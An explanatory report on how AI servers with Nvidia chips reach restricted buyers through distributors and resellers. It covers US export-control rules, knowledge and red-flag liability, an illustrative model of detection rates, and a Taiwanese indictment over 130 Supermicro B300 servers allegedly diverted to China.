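# Distributor and reseller risk in AI hardware supply chains

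## How AI servers are sold, and which checks the law requires

Distributor and reseller risk is the risk that a company selling AI chips or servers to a middleman ends up supplying a buyer the law forbids it to supply. The goods are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, and the servers that hold them. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful ones to China and a number of other countries. Organisations there still want them, and one way to get them is to have somebody else place the order.

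The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces the restrictions. It began controlling advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has revised the controls repeatedly since. The preamble to its newest rule in the series, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists the uses the agency fears: better weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, attacks on computer networks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS has also eased its policy. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip, and comparable or weaker chips, to China, and began judging those applications case by case.

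### From the chip to the end user

Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, has TSMC manufacture them, mostly in Taiwan. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, commonly with eight GPUs each. A *vendor* is the chip designer or server maker whose product is for sale. A *distributor* buys from vendors, stocks and ships the goods, and sells mostly to *resellers*, which are often small local firms. Resellers sell to the *end user*, the organisation that will install and run the hardware. An *intermediary* is any distributor, reseller or broker between the vendor and the end user.

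AI servers are sold through several channels. The biggest cloud companies negotiate their supply directly with Nvidia, although a contract manufacturer usually builds the machines and so is formally an intermediary between them. Many large companies and public bodies buy finished servers directly from a server maker. Smaller buyers, and buyers in places where the server maker has no sales office, tend to go through a distributor and then a reseller, who may add credit, installation and support. Other users rent computing time from a data centre operator, who holds the servers.

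Nvidia sells most of its data centre GPUs through server makers and other partners, according to TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026). Nvidia classes distributors and server makers as direct customers, and the companies that buy through them, such as cloud companies, as indirect customers. On the longest route, the hardware changes hands four times between Nvidia and the end user. Each seller knows its own buyer but may know nothing about the next one.

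*Diversion* means moving controlled goods to a buyer, country or use that the export rules forbid. It can happen at any sale in the supply chain, with or without a *front company*, which poses as the end user to hide the real one. Reuters, cited by TechRadar, put the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips on China's grey market at around $1 million in April 2026.

Sellers protect themselves with *know-your-customer (KYC) checks*, which establish that a buyer exists, is who it says it is, can pay and may lawfully buy. These checks normally cover only the immediate buyer. A *look-through check* also covers that buyer's customer. A seller may also ask for an *end-user certificate*, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. Nvidia also keeps a *whitelist* of buyers approved for its most controlled products. The law requires some of these measures in some sales,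 depending first on whether the sale needs a licence.

### When a sale needs a licence

Export rules depend on the product, the destination and the customer. BIS gives controlled products classification numbers, including 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The agency grades chips mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. To add up different chips, analysts often convert them into *H100-equivalents*, units of computing power equal to one H100.

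The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign goods produced with US technology, software or equipment, which is how Washington claims authority over a chip made in Taiwan or a server assembled in a third country. A chip covered by the rule stays covered after somebody builds it into a foreign-made board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A sale from a Singapore company to a Malaysian one can therefore need permission from BIS, even with no American party and no American port involved. Shipments from one foreign country to another, called re-exports, and handovers within one foreign country, called in-country transfers, fall under the same rules as the original export.

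A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the current licensing policy. BIS presumes denial for nearly all sales to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", its list of places under a US arms embargo. That group includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. BIS reviews applications case by case only for certain lower-performance items going to China and Macau. Sales to another set of countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, also need licences, but BIS presumes approval. For Japan, Taiwan and most of Europe, the destination alone does not trigger a licence requirement.

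A customer's identity can trigger a licence requirement wherever the customer is located. BIS keeps an *Entity List* of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. Since November 2023 it has also required a licence to send advanced AI hardware to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, even if the buyer is in Tokyo or Kuala Lumpur. Exporters apparently doubted whether this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that had absorbed it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirms that the requirement still applies.

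In November 2026 BIS went further and explained how broadly it reads the requirement's key phrase, that the goods are "for an entity" headquartered in such a country. According to the agency, as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the phrase covers a sale in which the Chinese company was the purchaser "directly or indirectly", whoever the paperwork names as consignee. It also covers a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. BIS maintains that the rule has always meant this and advises companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls the agency's claims about past data centre deals with remote Chinese users "significant but contestable".

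### Knowledge, red flags and liability

A vendor that ships to a Taiwanese distributor needs no licence if the buyer is Taiwanese, as the distributor claims. If the claim is false, the vendor's legal position depends on what it knew. The export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. An investigator may infer such awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them. The definition has been in the regulations since 1996 and borrows from the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which has used the same test since 1988. NYU's compliance and enforcement blog points out that the test in that act covers companies whose agents pay bribes for them. That situation closely resembles a restricted sale through a distributor.

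For a long time BIS did not strictly enforce the broad knowledge standard. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) dates the change to July 2025, when Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, agreed to a $140 million resolution with the Justice Department and BIS over exports to China. BIS based its part of the settlement on what Cadence had reason to know, including its awareness that a violation was highly probable, and did not rely on proof of actual knowledge. This was consistent with guidance BIS had issued in 2024 and May 2025.

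In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS explains how a seller can avoid guilty knowledge. The seller should first check whether the sale shows any *red flags*, meaning facts that oblige it to ask further questions before shipping. If there are none, it may rely on what the customer has told it and repeat this in official documents, with no general duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire into the end use, the end user and the final country, weigh the answers, and hold the shipment or consult BIS if doubt remains.

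Under BIS guidance on "self-blinding", a firm may not avoid red flags by cutting off information that would reach it in the normal course of business, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. Such a policy does not protect the firm, and BIS usually counts it as an aggravating factor when it sets a penalty. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, so a salesperson's private suspicion may be enough to expose the firm to liability.

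BIS can impose a civil fine of several hundred thousand dollars per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. For a plain breach of a licence requirement based on destination, it does not have to show that the exporter knew anything. Criminal punishment under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a wilful violation, which broadly means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke. The maximum is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A careless vendor whose servers reach China through a reseller therefore risks a large civil fine, but is unlikely to be prosecuted unless prosecutors can show that someone inside the company understood what was happening.

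### After the distributor resells

Suppose a server maker sells a hundred machines to a distributor in Japan, which sells them to a Japanese reseller, which ships them to Shenzhen without a licence. Neither the sale to the distributor nor the sale within Japan needs a licence based on destination. The shipment to Shenzhen is a re-export that does need one, so the reseller has broken the law. The distributor has also broken it if it knew where the machines were going when it sold them. The server maker has too if, when it shipped the machines, it knew they would go to Shenzhen or was aware of a high probability that they would. If the Chinese buyer was behind the order from the start, BIS could also argue, on its reading of "for an entity", that the server maker's shipment to Japan needed a licence.

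TechRadar reports that Nvidia has long held that companies reselling servers with its chips must make sure the sales comply with US rules. Resellers do have that duty, but the vendor's own liability depends on its own knowledge, and the vendor cannot transfer that liability to its distributor by contract. Vendors can also become liable after delivery, because the regulations forbid anyone to sell, finance, store, forward or service an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The law firm MassPoint writes that this ban, known as General Prohibition Ten, "follows things". For example, a server maker that learns in March that its January shipment went to Shenzhen may not keep repairing the machines.

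These rules leave a vendor considerable room to be honestly unaware of who ends up with its servers. Its distributor is a known company with a credit history, and the vendor can legally rely on the distributor's word about the customer unless there is a red flag. Enforcement is easiest against firms with offices and assets within reach of US authorities, which usually means the vendor and sometimes the distributor. US law also applies to a small reseller in southern China, but the US government has few ways to make it comply.

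### The licence rule of November 2026

An interim final rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The rule took effect at once, with comments open until 19 January 2027, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS chose the five countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The agency reviews applications case by case, considering US security interests, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

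For a server maker that sells through distributors, the change in the kind of legal duty may matter more than the list of countries. Before November, it could ship to a distributor in Singapore without a licence unless it had reason to suspect a forbidden customer. Now shipping without a licence is a violation regardless of what the server maker knew or believed, unless an exclusion applies.

The rule also covers servers already in the region. Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, had been advertising restricted servers to Russian customers on Telegram. In October 2026 it offered 80 machines built on Nvidia's B300 platform, which it said were in Malaysia and could be shipped to Russia through Hong Kong. WireScreen, the research firm that found the advertisements, could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted chips. On the day the rule took effect, Runli warned its followers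 that re-exporting servers held in Malaysian or Hong Kong warehouses might no longer be legal. TechRadar notes that shipping them to Russia had never been legal. The rule added a requirement for a US licence to transfer such servers even within Malaysia.

The rule requires sellers to name the end user in only some sales. General BIS rules, which are much older than November 2026, require a licence application to identify the parties to the transaction. They define the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the goods, and expressly exclude forwarding agents and intermediaries. A distributor buying for its own warehouse does not yet have an end user to name. Vendors that used to stock a warehouse in Singapore and leave the distributor to find customers will presumably have to wait for a customer's order or persuade BIS to license the stock.

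Sales in the five countries to a company headquartered in the United States, or with a US parent, need no licence if the exporter reports them every month. According to the National Law Review summary, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, "any additional end users", and the product, quantity and date. The exporter must therefore identify end users beyond the immediate buyer, but the report is due on the first business day of the following month, so BIS may learn their names only after the servers have arrived.

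A sale to a distributor in Taiwan or Japan requires neither document. The rule's other main control, on data centres, applies there as it does everywhere. A seller needs a licence if it knows the hardware will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, elsewhere in Group D:5, or in Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. The seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns or controls them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that it is a red flag if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information. Unless the seller resolves that red flag, BIS will presume the seller knew of the forbidden use.

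This reverses the general guidance, under which a seller who has heard nothing suspicious may go ahead. It comes close to requiring sellers to look past the immediate buyer, but it assumes there is a data centre they can question. It is much less clear how the check works when a distributor does not know, or has not said, which data centre will get the machines.

Names that do reach BIS may not reach officials in the importing country. Shortly after the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, so customs officers could check whether the equipment later left the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

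## Why an order through a known distributor gets fewer questions

Like Malaysian customs officers, a vendor that sells through distributors may not know which companies are behind these orders, and it often has no pressing reason to find out. Its distributor is a familiar firm that has paid its bills for years, and vendors tend to treat that record as a safeguard. Nvidia did so publicly in July 2026, after Taiwanese authorities detained one of its employees over an alleged smuggling scheme. "We primarily sell our products to well-known partners," a spokesperson said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. The spokesperson said these partners, including server makers, "help us ensure that all sales comply with U.S. export control rules".

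A long trading record is good evidence about the distributor. It is much weaker evidence about a customer the distributor took on last month.

### What each seller checks

Suppose a front company for a Chinese buyer, formed last year in Southeast Asia, wants a hundred AI servers at $500,000 each. If it orders directly from the server maker, the compliance staff see a young firm with no other business and $50 million to spend. That looks a lot like the red flags in BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*. They include a customer with little or no business background, an offer of cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance, a buyer unfamiliar with the product's performance, and a refusal of routine installation.

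Now suppose the same company orders from a local reseller, which orders from a publicly listed distributor. The vendor's customer is the distributor, and the warning signs either vanish or have an innocent explanation. The distributor has traded for decades, buys on ordinary credit terms, knows the product well, and orders servers to resell them. It declines installation because the reseller will do that. The vendor's staff read its audited accounts and correctly conclude that it exists and can pay, but this doesn't tell them where the servers will go.

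The distributor checks the reseller in much the same way, and only the reseller deals with the front company. The reseller is often the smallest of the three sellers, with the fewest compliance staff, and a $50 million order may be the largest it has ever had. All three sellers can truthfully report that they checked their customer, but the front company has faced only one check, probably the weakest. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, an article on an investigation in Singapore, calls this a structural weakness of export controls, which assume that intermediaries can be trusted to enforce limits on end use.

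One red flag on the BIS list, uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user, does fit a distributor's order. BIS gives the example of a distributor with no factory ordering chipmaking equipment that the supplier would ordinarily customise or install. It adds that the uncertainty matters most for goods whose user the supplier would typically know, including advanced computing items. A broad reading makes almost any order of AI servers for a distributor's own stock a red flag, while a narrow reading covers only systems that the vendor would customise or install. On either reading, the distributor can answer the vendor's question by naming a customer, which may be a front company set up for that purpose.

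Vendors are sometimes closer to the end user than this suggests. In its annual report, the *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), Supermicro reports reaching thousands of end users through indirect sales over three years. It also describes close contact with its sales partners and end customers, and says it often works with the end customer's technical staff to choose a configuration. A vendor with that much contact cannot easily claim that it could not reach the end user. But an engineer who discusses configurations learns what the machines need to do, and a competent front company will have somebody who can hold that conversation. Other staff handle questions about ownership and financing, and they may never hear of the customer. Supermicro's chief revenue officer told customers in the company's July 2026 *Taiwan Business Update* (2026) that managing "a multi-tier distribution model" was a challenge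 for the whole industry.

### Whose money the vendor sees

The front company pays the reseller, the reseller pays the distributor, and the distributor pays the vendor from an account the vendor already knows. The vendor therefore doesn't see where the money came from, which may be the best clue to a front company. A firm that has $50 million but no trading history must have got the money from somebody. A vendor selling directly might ask for bank statements, or notice that the transfer came from an unrelated company in Hong Kong. When the order goes through a distributor, the reseller is the only seller that could notice this.

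Taiwanese prosecutors allege something similar in a case involving Albatron Technology, a listed distributor. Domino Theory, citing the trade publication Digitimes, reports that Albatron's involvement kept Supermicro from looking into where the buyer's money came from.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to ask fewer questions. A seller that extends credit loses money if the buyer defaults, so credit departments ask hard questions even when the law does not require any. A vendor that sells through a distributor bears the credit risk of the distributor, not of the end user. If the end user turns out to be a shell company with no assets, the reseller or the distributor takes the loss. This removes the one risk that would have led the vendor to investigate the end user in its own interest. The vendor still faces export risk, but that risk is less likely to show up in its accounts.

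### Who gains from not asking

Sales staff benefit when an order goes through. Supermicro's annual report describes incentive bonuses that reward individual as well as company performance. Such bonuses are common and don't suggest anything improper, but a salesperson who holds up a $50 million order to ask about the reseller's customer may be putting their own pay at risk.

Smuggling adds a much larger sum. According to TNW (2026), a technology news site, a B300 server sells for about $1 million in China, close to double the American price. On a hundred servers the difference is roughly $50 million, which the people who arrange the deal can divide among themselves. The order hardly matters to the vendor as a company. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026. A $50 million order would be about 0.05% of that, even if Nvidia received the whole price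 of the servers.

The company has a great deal to lose from a diverted order and very little to gain, but an individual employee can have more to gain than to lose. When prosecutors indicted an Nvidia manager in August 2026, the company responded that its employees "have every incentive to work diligently with customers to ensure compliance", according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. That is plausible for an employee whose only income from Nvidia's sales is a salary and shares, but it stops being true once somebody offers them a cut of the resale price.

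The law also gives vendors a reason not to ask questions. Liability often depends on what the vendor knew, so a vendor that gets a worrying answer from a distributor must investigate, hold the order or risk a penalty. A vendor that never asks and sees no red flag has no such duty.

This protection has limits. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded Nvidia of the guidance against self-blinding, and Nvidia warns its investors that it may face penalties "even if the violation occurred without our knowledge". But without a red flag, a firm that never adds a question to its order form does not go against the guidance, while one that tells its staff not to listen does.

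A 2024 Senate inquiry into cheaper chips gives some idea of how companies behave under these incentives. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, by the majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose products kept turning up in Russian weapons. All four told the staff that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion. The staff replied that it must then come from their customers' customers, which was a reason to look harder at distributors. None of the four was auditing every distributor's export controls each year.

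In July 2023, somebody emailed a senior investigator at Texas Instruments about a customer of the company's largest distributor. The sender named the families of parts and attached photographs of boxes said to be bound for Russia. The company investigated and blocked the customer, and so did the distributor. Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor, so it did not find out whether the process that had let this customer through was letting others through as well. The parts were mostly ordinary chips that sell in enormous numbers. A vendor of half-million-dollar servers has far fewer sales to follow, so the same neglect would be harder to excuse.

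### Whether distributors police their resellers

If vendors rely on the distributor to check the end user, the checks may not get done. A distributor earns its margin when the reseller buys, whoever the reseller's customer is. Asking questions takes staff time and may offend a reseller who can take the order to a competing distributor. If the distributor learns something damaging, it loses the sale and has knowledge that could make it liable, whereas if it learns nothing, it can point to the reseller's signed assurances. The distributor also doesn't bear the harm from a diverted server, which falls on the security of the United States and its allies.

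However, a reseller or distributor caught diverting hardware can lose its supply contract, which hurts because AI servers are scarce. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia drew up its whitelist of approved buyers in July 2026 and investigated the firms it planned to keep supplying. A firm left off the list loses all future sales of the products it covers, which may well be worth more than one illegal order. Nvidia also says that diverted products get no service, support or updates, but that penalty falls mainly on the final buyer, who may have allowed for it in the price.

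The threat of losing a contract works only if the vendor is likely to find out and willing to act, and neither is certain. In her letter, Warren complains that Nvidia kept listing Supermicro in its partner network after US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, over about $510 million of servers. Nvidia had grounds for keeping Supermicro, because prosecutors did not charge the company itself. Still, a large partner could reasonably conclude that it would survive a scandal that would ruin a small reseller. The threat is also weak against a reseller set up for a handful of deals, because it has no long relationship to lose. The threat probably keeps established resellers careful about customers who look suspicious, but it gives them much less reason to look for warning signs in customers who don't.

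Banks faced a similar problem with dirty money, as the Senate staff note, and governments changed their incentives by law. US banks must carry out customer due diligence in proportion to the risk and report suspicious transactions. In 2013, two regulators each fined TD Bank $37.5 million for failing to detect and report such activity in time. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics told the subcommittee that after her colleagues published data in 2023 on chips reaching Russia, several financial institutions contacted them, but no chip company did. BIS guidance on export controls recommends, but does not require, that banks screen their customers and, "where appropriate, customers' customers" against lists of firms that have shipped sensitive goods to Russia. The general guidance for exporters does not go that far unless there is a red flag.

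### A model with three numbers

The detection rates below are invented to illustrate the effect of these habits, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose a vendor selling directly detects a front company 60% of the time, and a distributor detects one 20% of the time because it asks fewer questions and has less reason to ask.

A front company that orders directly is then caught 60% of the time. One that orders through the distributor is caught 20% of the time if the vendor checks only the distributor. If the vendor also checks the distributor's customer as thoroughly as it would in a direct sale, the front company gets past the vendor 40% of the time and past the distributor 80% of the time. If the two checks are independent, it gets past both 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, so it is caught 68% of the time. The table also shows the rates if the vendor improves its own check to catch 80%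 of front companies.

| Route | Caught, vendor's check at 60% | Caught, vendor's check at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | 60% | 80% |
| Through the distributor, distributor's check only | 20% | 20% |
| Through the distributor, both checks | 68% | 84% |

The improvement does nothing for orders in the middle row, and it gives smugglers a reason to move there. If they start by sending half their orders directly and half through the distributor, where only its own check applies, the sellers catch 40% overall. When the vendor's check improves to 80%, the overall rate rises to 50% if nobody changes route, but falls to 20% if all the smugglers switch to the distributor. In that case, the vendor has spent more on compliance and the sellers stop half as many front companies. The vendor's direct sales would also look cleaner, so it might conclude from its own records that the new checks had worked.

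Using the channel costs money, which limits the switching. The price gap that TNW reported gives a rough idea of how much. This example assumes that a smuggler gains $500,000 on each server that gets through and loses only the sale if caught. If the vendor's check catches 60% of attempts, a direct order is worth an average of $200,000 a server. An order through the distributor gets through 80% of the time, so it is worth more as long as the intermediaries' extra charges stay below $250,000 a server. If the vendor's check catches 80%, the direct order is worth only $100,000, and the smuggler could pay intermediaries up to $375,000. Stricter direct checks therefore also increase the bribe that a smuggler can afford to offer a distributor's staff. If orders through the distributor face both checks and the vendor's catches 60%, they are worth only $160,000 a server even with no extra charges,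 so the smuggler does better to order directly.

The 68% assumes that the two checks are independent, and they may not be. If the vendor and the distributor both look at the same company website and forged end-user certificate, they will tend to be fooled together. In the worst case, the distributor detects only front companies the vendor would have detected anyway, and the combined rate stays at 60%. The combined rate could reach 80% if each detects what the other misses, perhaps because the distributor knows the local market and the vendor knows what a real data centre needs.

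A vendor may also check less carefully because a trusted distributor has vouched for the customer. If the vendor's detection rate falls below 50% as a result, the two checks together catch fewer front companies than the vendor would have caught alone in a direct sale. If someone at the distributor is part of the scheme, the distributor's 20% detection rate falls to zero, and that person can coach the front company on answering the vendor's questions.

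An order through a distributor could also be safer than a direct one. A distributor in Jakarta that visits its customers might spot a front company more often than a compliance team in California does. The argument that distributor orders are riskier requires only that end users face a weaker check through the distributor than they would face directly, and that smugglers can choose between the two routes. Smugglers almost certainly can. Whether the check is weaker varies by distributor, and a vendor that has never asked how its distributor checks end users does not know.

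### Whether a listed distributor is safer

A listed distributor looks like a safer customer than a buyer nobody has heard of. It has a share price and a reputation to protect, it must publish audited accounts, and it keeps records that a small trading company would not.

A vendor choosing between a listed distributor and an obscure one should probably prefer the listed one if both serve the same end users. But comparing an unknown buyer with a known distributor is misleading, because the distributor may be buying for that same buyer.

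A listed company has more to lose, but the loss falls largely on its shareholders, and an executive or sales manager who takes a share of the proceeds may still profit. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged the chief executive of Albatron, a listed company that Chen (2026), in *Albatron GM detained in Nvidia-linked Supermicro smuggling probe*, describes as one of Taiwan's most active authorised distributors of American technology brands. The charges are untried, but they show that prosecutors think a listed distributor's own management could be involved. A distributor's reputation protects the vendor least when its management is involved.

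Disclosure helps less than it seems to, because auditors mainly test whether the accounts are accurate. A sale to a front company can pass that test because the goods were shipped and paid for. A listing doesn't guarantee accurate accounts either. Domino Theory notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Supermicro, a listed company, $17.5 million in 2020 for widespread accounting violations.

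The strongest part of the objection is that sales through a distributor leave better records. Investigators can follow the invoices, delivery notes and emails, and people who know this may hesitate to leave such a trail. But the records help mostly after the servers have gone, and the trail may end at the reseller if the distributor never recorded the reseller's customers.

If vendors ask fewer questions about orders from listed distributors, front companies will want to buy through those distributors, which would weaken the safety record that justified the lighter treatment. In the model, a listed distributor would have to detect front companies 60% of the time, three times the assumed rate, before an order that relied on its check alone was as safe as a direct sale. Concern for its share price might push a distributor to do that well, but only if someone there is checking the resellers'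 customers. Settling whether listed distributors are safer would require diversion rates for listed and unlisted distributors, which neither BIS nor the vendors publish.

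## The Taiwan case: 130 servers ordered through a listed distributor

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over an order for 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Albatron, a listed distributor whose chief executive is among the accused, placed the order. The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China and that customs officers stopped the other 56 on their way out. Supermicro and Nvidia had applied most of the checks a careful seller would want, including a site visit, so the case shows fairly precisely how such checks can fail. No court has ruled on the case yet, and nearly everything below is the prosecutors' account as newspapers reported it.

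### The controls on the sale

UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, a Taiwanese report on the indictment, lists the conditions for buying these servers. A buyer first had to pass Nvidia's review and get onto a whitelist, so Nvidia was already approving buyers in 2025, before it drew up the list reported in July 2026. The buyer then had to submit signed statements about the end user and the end use. Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, Nvidia's Taiwan branch and the two parent companies all reviewed the application. The buyer could not resell the servers. If it ordered eight or more servers, sales and technical staff from both companies had to inspect the site where the machines would go. Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary also checked where a buyer's money came from.

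US law required much less, since a sale to a Taiwanese company for use in Taiwan generally needed no licence. The main protection was therefore the companies' own rules, which depended on the employees who applied them.

### Preparing the order

The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that trades in servers. Prosecutors allege that in February 2025 its owner and its general manager planned with unidentified people to control a company in Japan that could serve as a stopover for resold servers. Flying Tiger later obtained whitelist status, but reports of the indictment do not give the exact date or explain how a server reseller qualified to buy 130 servers for its own use. BIS treats a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business as a red flag, and this one was visible without an investigation.

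Flying Tiger then learned of a man who wanted to buy servers, and from July 2025 its two managers allegedly recruited help inside the companies that would review the order:

- Lin, a senior sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, explained the review process so that Flying Tiger could prepare its documents in advance. Lin also asked Chang, a senior partner manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, for an allocation of servers.
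- Lu, who ran Albatron as its general manager, arranged for Flying Tiger to buy through Albatron, which advanced the money.
- Tsai, a project manager at the data centre company Chief Telecom, made it look as if Flying Tiger was renting a working server room there.

On 8 September 2025, Flying Tiger's general manager completed Supermicro's declaration, naming Flying Tiger as the end user, Taiwan as the country of installation and a rented room at Chief Telecom as the site. The manager also promised that the servers would not go to anyone under US sanctions and accepted that US export rules applied.

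### The site visit

Staff from Supermicro and Nvidia inspected the data centre two days later. Chang, Lin and Lu went with them, along with colleagues who, according to prosecutors, did not know about the plan. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease. The room it claimed to rent did not have enough power or bandwidth for 130 servers, which together draw well over a megawatt. Prosecutors say Chang knew that the document was only a quotation and that the room was inadequate, and hid this from Nvidia's inspectors.

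Chang emailed senior people at Nvidia that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order, according to the Central News Agency report *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026). According to UDN's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*, Chang asked for that approval before the review had finished.

The alleged deception required little skill. A careful reader can tell a quotation, which only offers a price, from a signed lease. Asking Chief Telecom's management how much power Flying Tiger had contracted for would probably have revealed the problem without a site visit. The inspectors apparently didn't ask, perhaps because a senior colleague was vouching for the site.

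The review by four offices was also weaker than it sounds, because the parent companies had to rely largely on their Taiwanese staff for information about the site, and one of those employees was allegedly hiding the facts.

### Where the servers went

Supermicro agreed to sell all 130 servers and deliver them in three lots, of 2, 64 and 64. According to Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, the deliveries took place in January and March 2026.

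After the first two servers arrived, the original buyer could not pay. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that Flying Tiger feared Nvidia would drop it from the whitelist if it did not complete the purchase, so it turned to Albatron, and Lu introduced a buyer in mainland China. If that is right, the fear of losing its place on a list meant to keep servers out of China gave Flying Tiger another reason to sell there.

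A trader who knew of a second Chinese customer asked a friend, Wang, another senior sales manager at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary, whether any servers were available. Wang searched Supermicro's internal system, found that Albatron had some, and realised that Lin was selling them to China. Prosecutors allege that Wang hinted at this to Lin, who agreed to share the proceeds to keep the matter quiet.

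The table follows the prosecutors' account of each shipment. Customer A is the buyer found through Albatron, and customer B is the trader's.

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Route | Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Taiwan directly to China | A |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia | B |
| February, in two shipments | 24 | Through Indonesia | A |
| April | 8 | Through Japan, then Hong Kong | B |
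| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Bound for Japan | A |

The first four rows add up to the 74 servers that reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia. UDN has reported both February 12 and February 24 as the date the second February shipment left. Either way, all 66 servers from the first two lots had left Taiwan before Supermicro delivered the third lot in March. Reports of the indictment mention no inspection after the one in September. An inspection in early March would have shown that all 66 were missing, and Supermicro could have held back the last 64.

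The authorities discovered the scheme partly by accident. UDN reports that Coast Guard officers working on a drug-smuggling case noticed an exporter declaring AI servers with false documents. When the exporter tried to ship the last 56 servers to Japan, customs officers spotted irregularities and asked for a strategic high-tech goods licence from Taiwan's International Trade Administration. The exporter allegedly pasted together pages from Supermicro's website to support the application. Investigators made their first searches on 20 May, before any licence had been granted. The border check caught a problem that the vendors' controls had not, but 74 servers had already left Taiwan, 16 of them bound directly for China.

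### Who made money

Prosecutors put Flying Tiger's illegal proceeds at $21,205,531, or about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers. Zaobao describes the total as the amount left after paying for the servers. The prices TNW reported imply that a server sells for roughly $500,000 more in China than in the United States, so Flying Tiger kept a little over half of the difference. Other people along the route may have taken the rest, or Chinese buyers may have paid less earlier in the year.

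The employees who allegedly made the sale possible earned much less. Supermicro's two sales managers received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. Lu expected a bonus of NT$6 million (roughly $190,000) from Albatron but had received only about $5,000 of it. The companies paid these performance bonuses for orders they believed were genuine. The reports include no figure for Chang.

### Why the charges are forgery and breach of trust

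Eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery. Exporting these chips to China is not a criminal offence in Taiwan, so prosecutors there have to rely on other laws, according to the Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), an AFP report. The shipments may well have broken US law, but a court in Keelung does not try violations of US export rules.

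Breach of trust is the crime of betraying a duty to look after someone else's interests, so the prosecutors treat Nvidia and Supermicro as victims of their own staff. The prosecutors say the scheme undermined the companies' sales controls, hurt their reputations and share prices, and led the authorities to inspect all of their exports, which delayed deliveries and left the companies owing penalties to customers. The forgery charges concern paperwork that included a false end-user declaration and a false export licence application.

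Prosecutors asked for the maximum sentence of five years for Chang, Lin, Wang and the trader, three years for Tsai and for Flying Tiger's general manager, and eighteen months for the exporter. They asked for leniency for Lu, who confessed and cooperated. Flying Tiger's owner has fled, and the authorities are looking for him.

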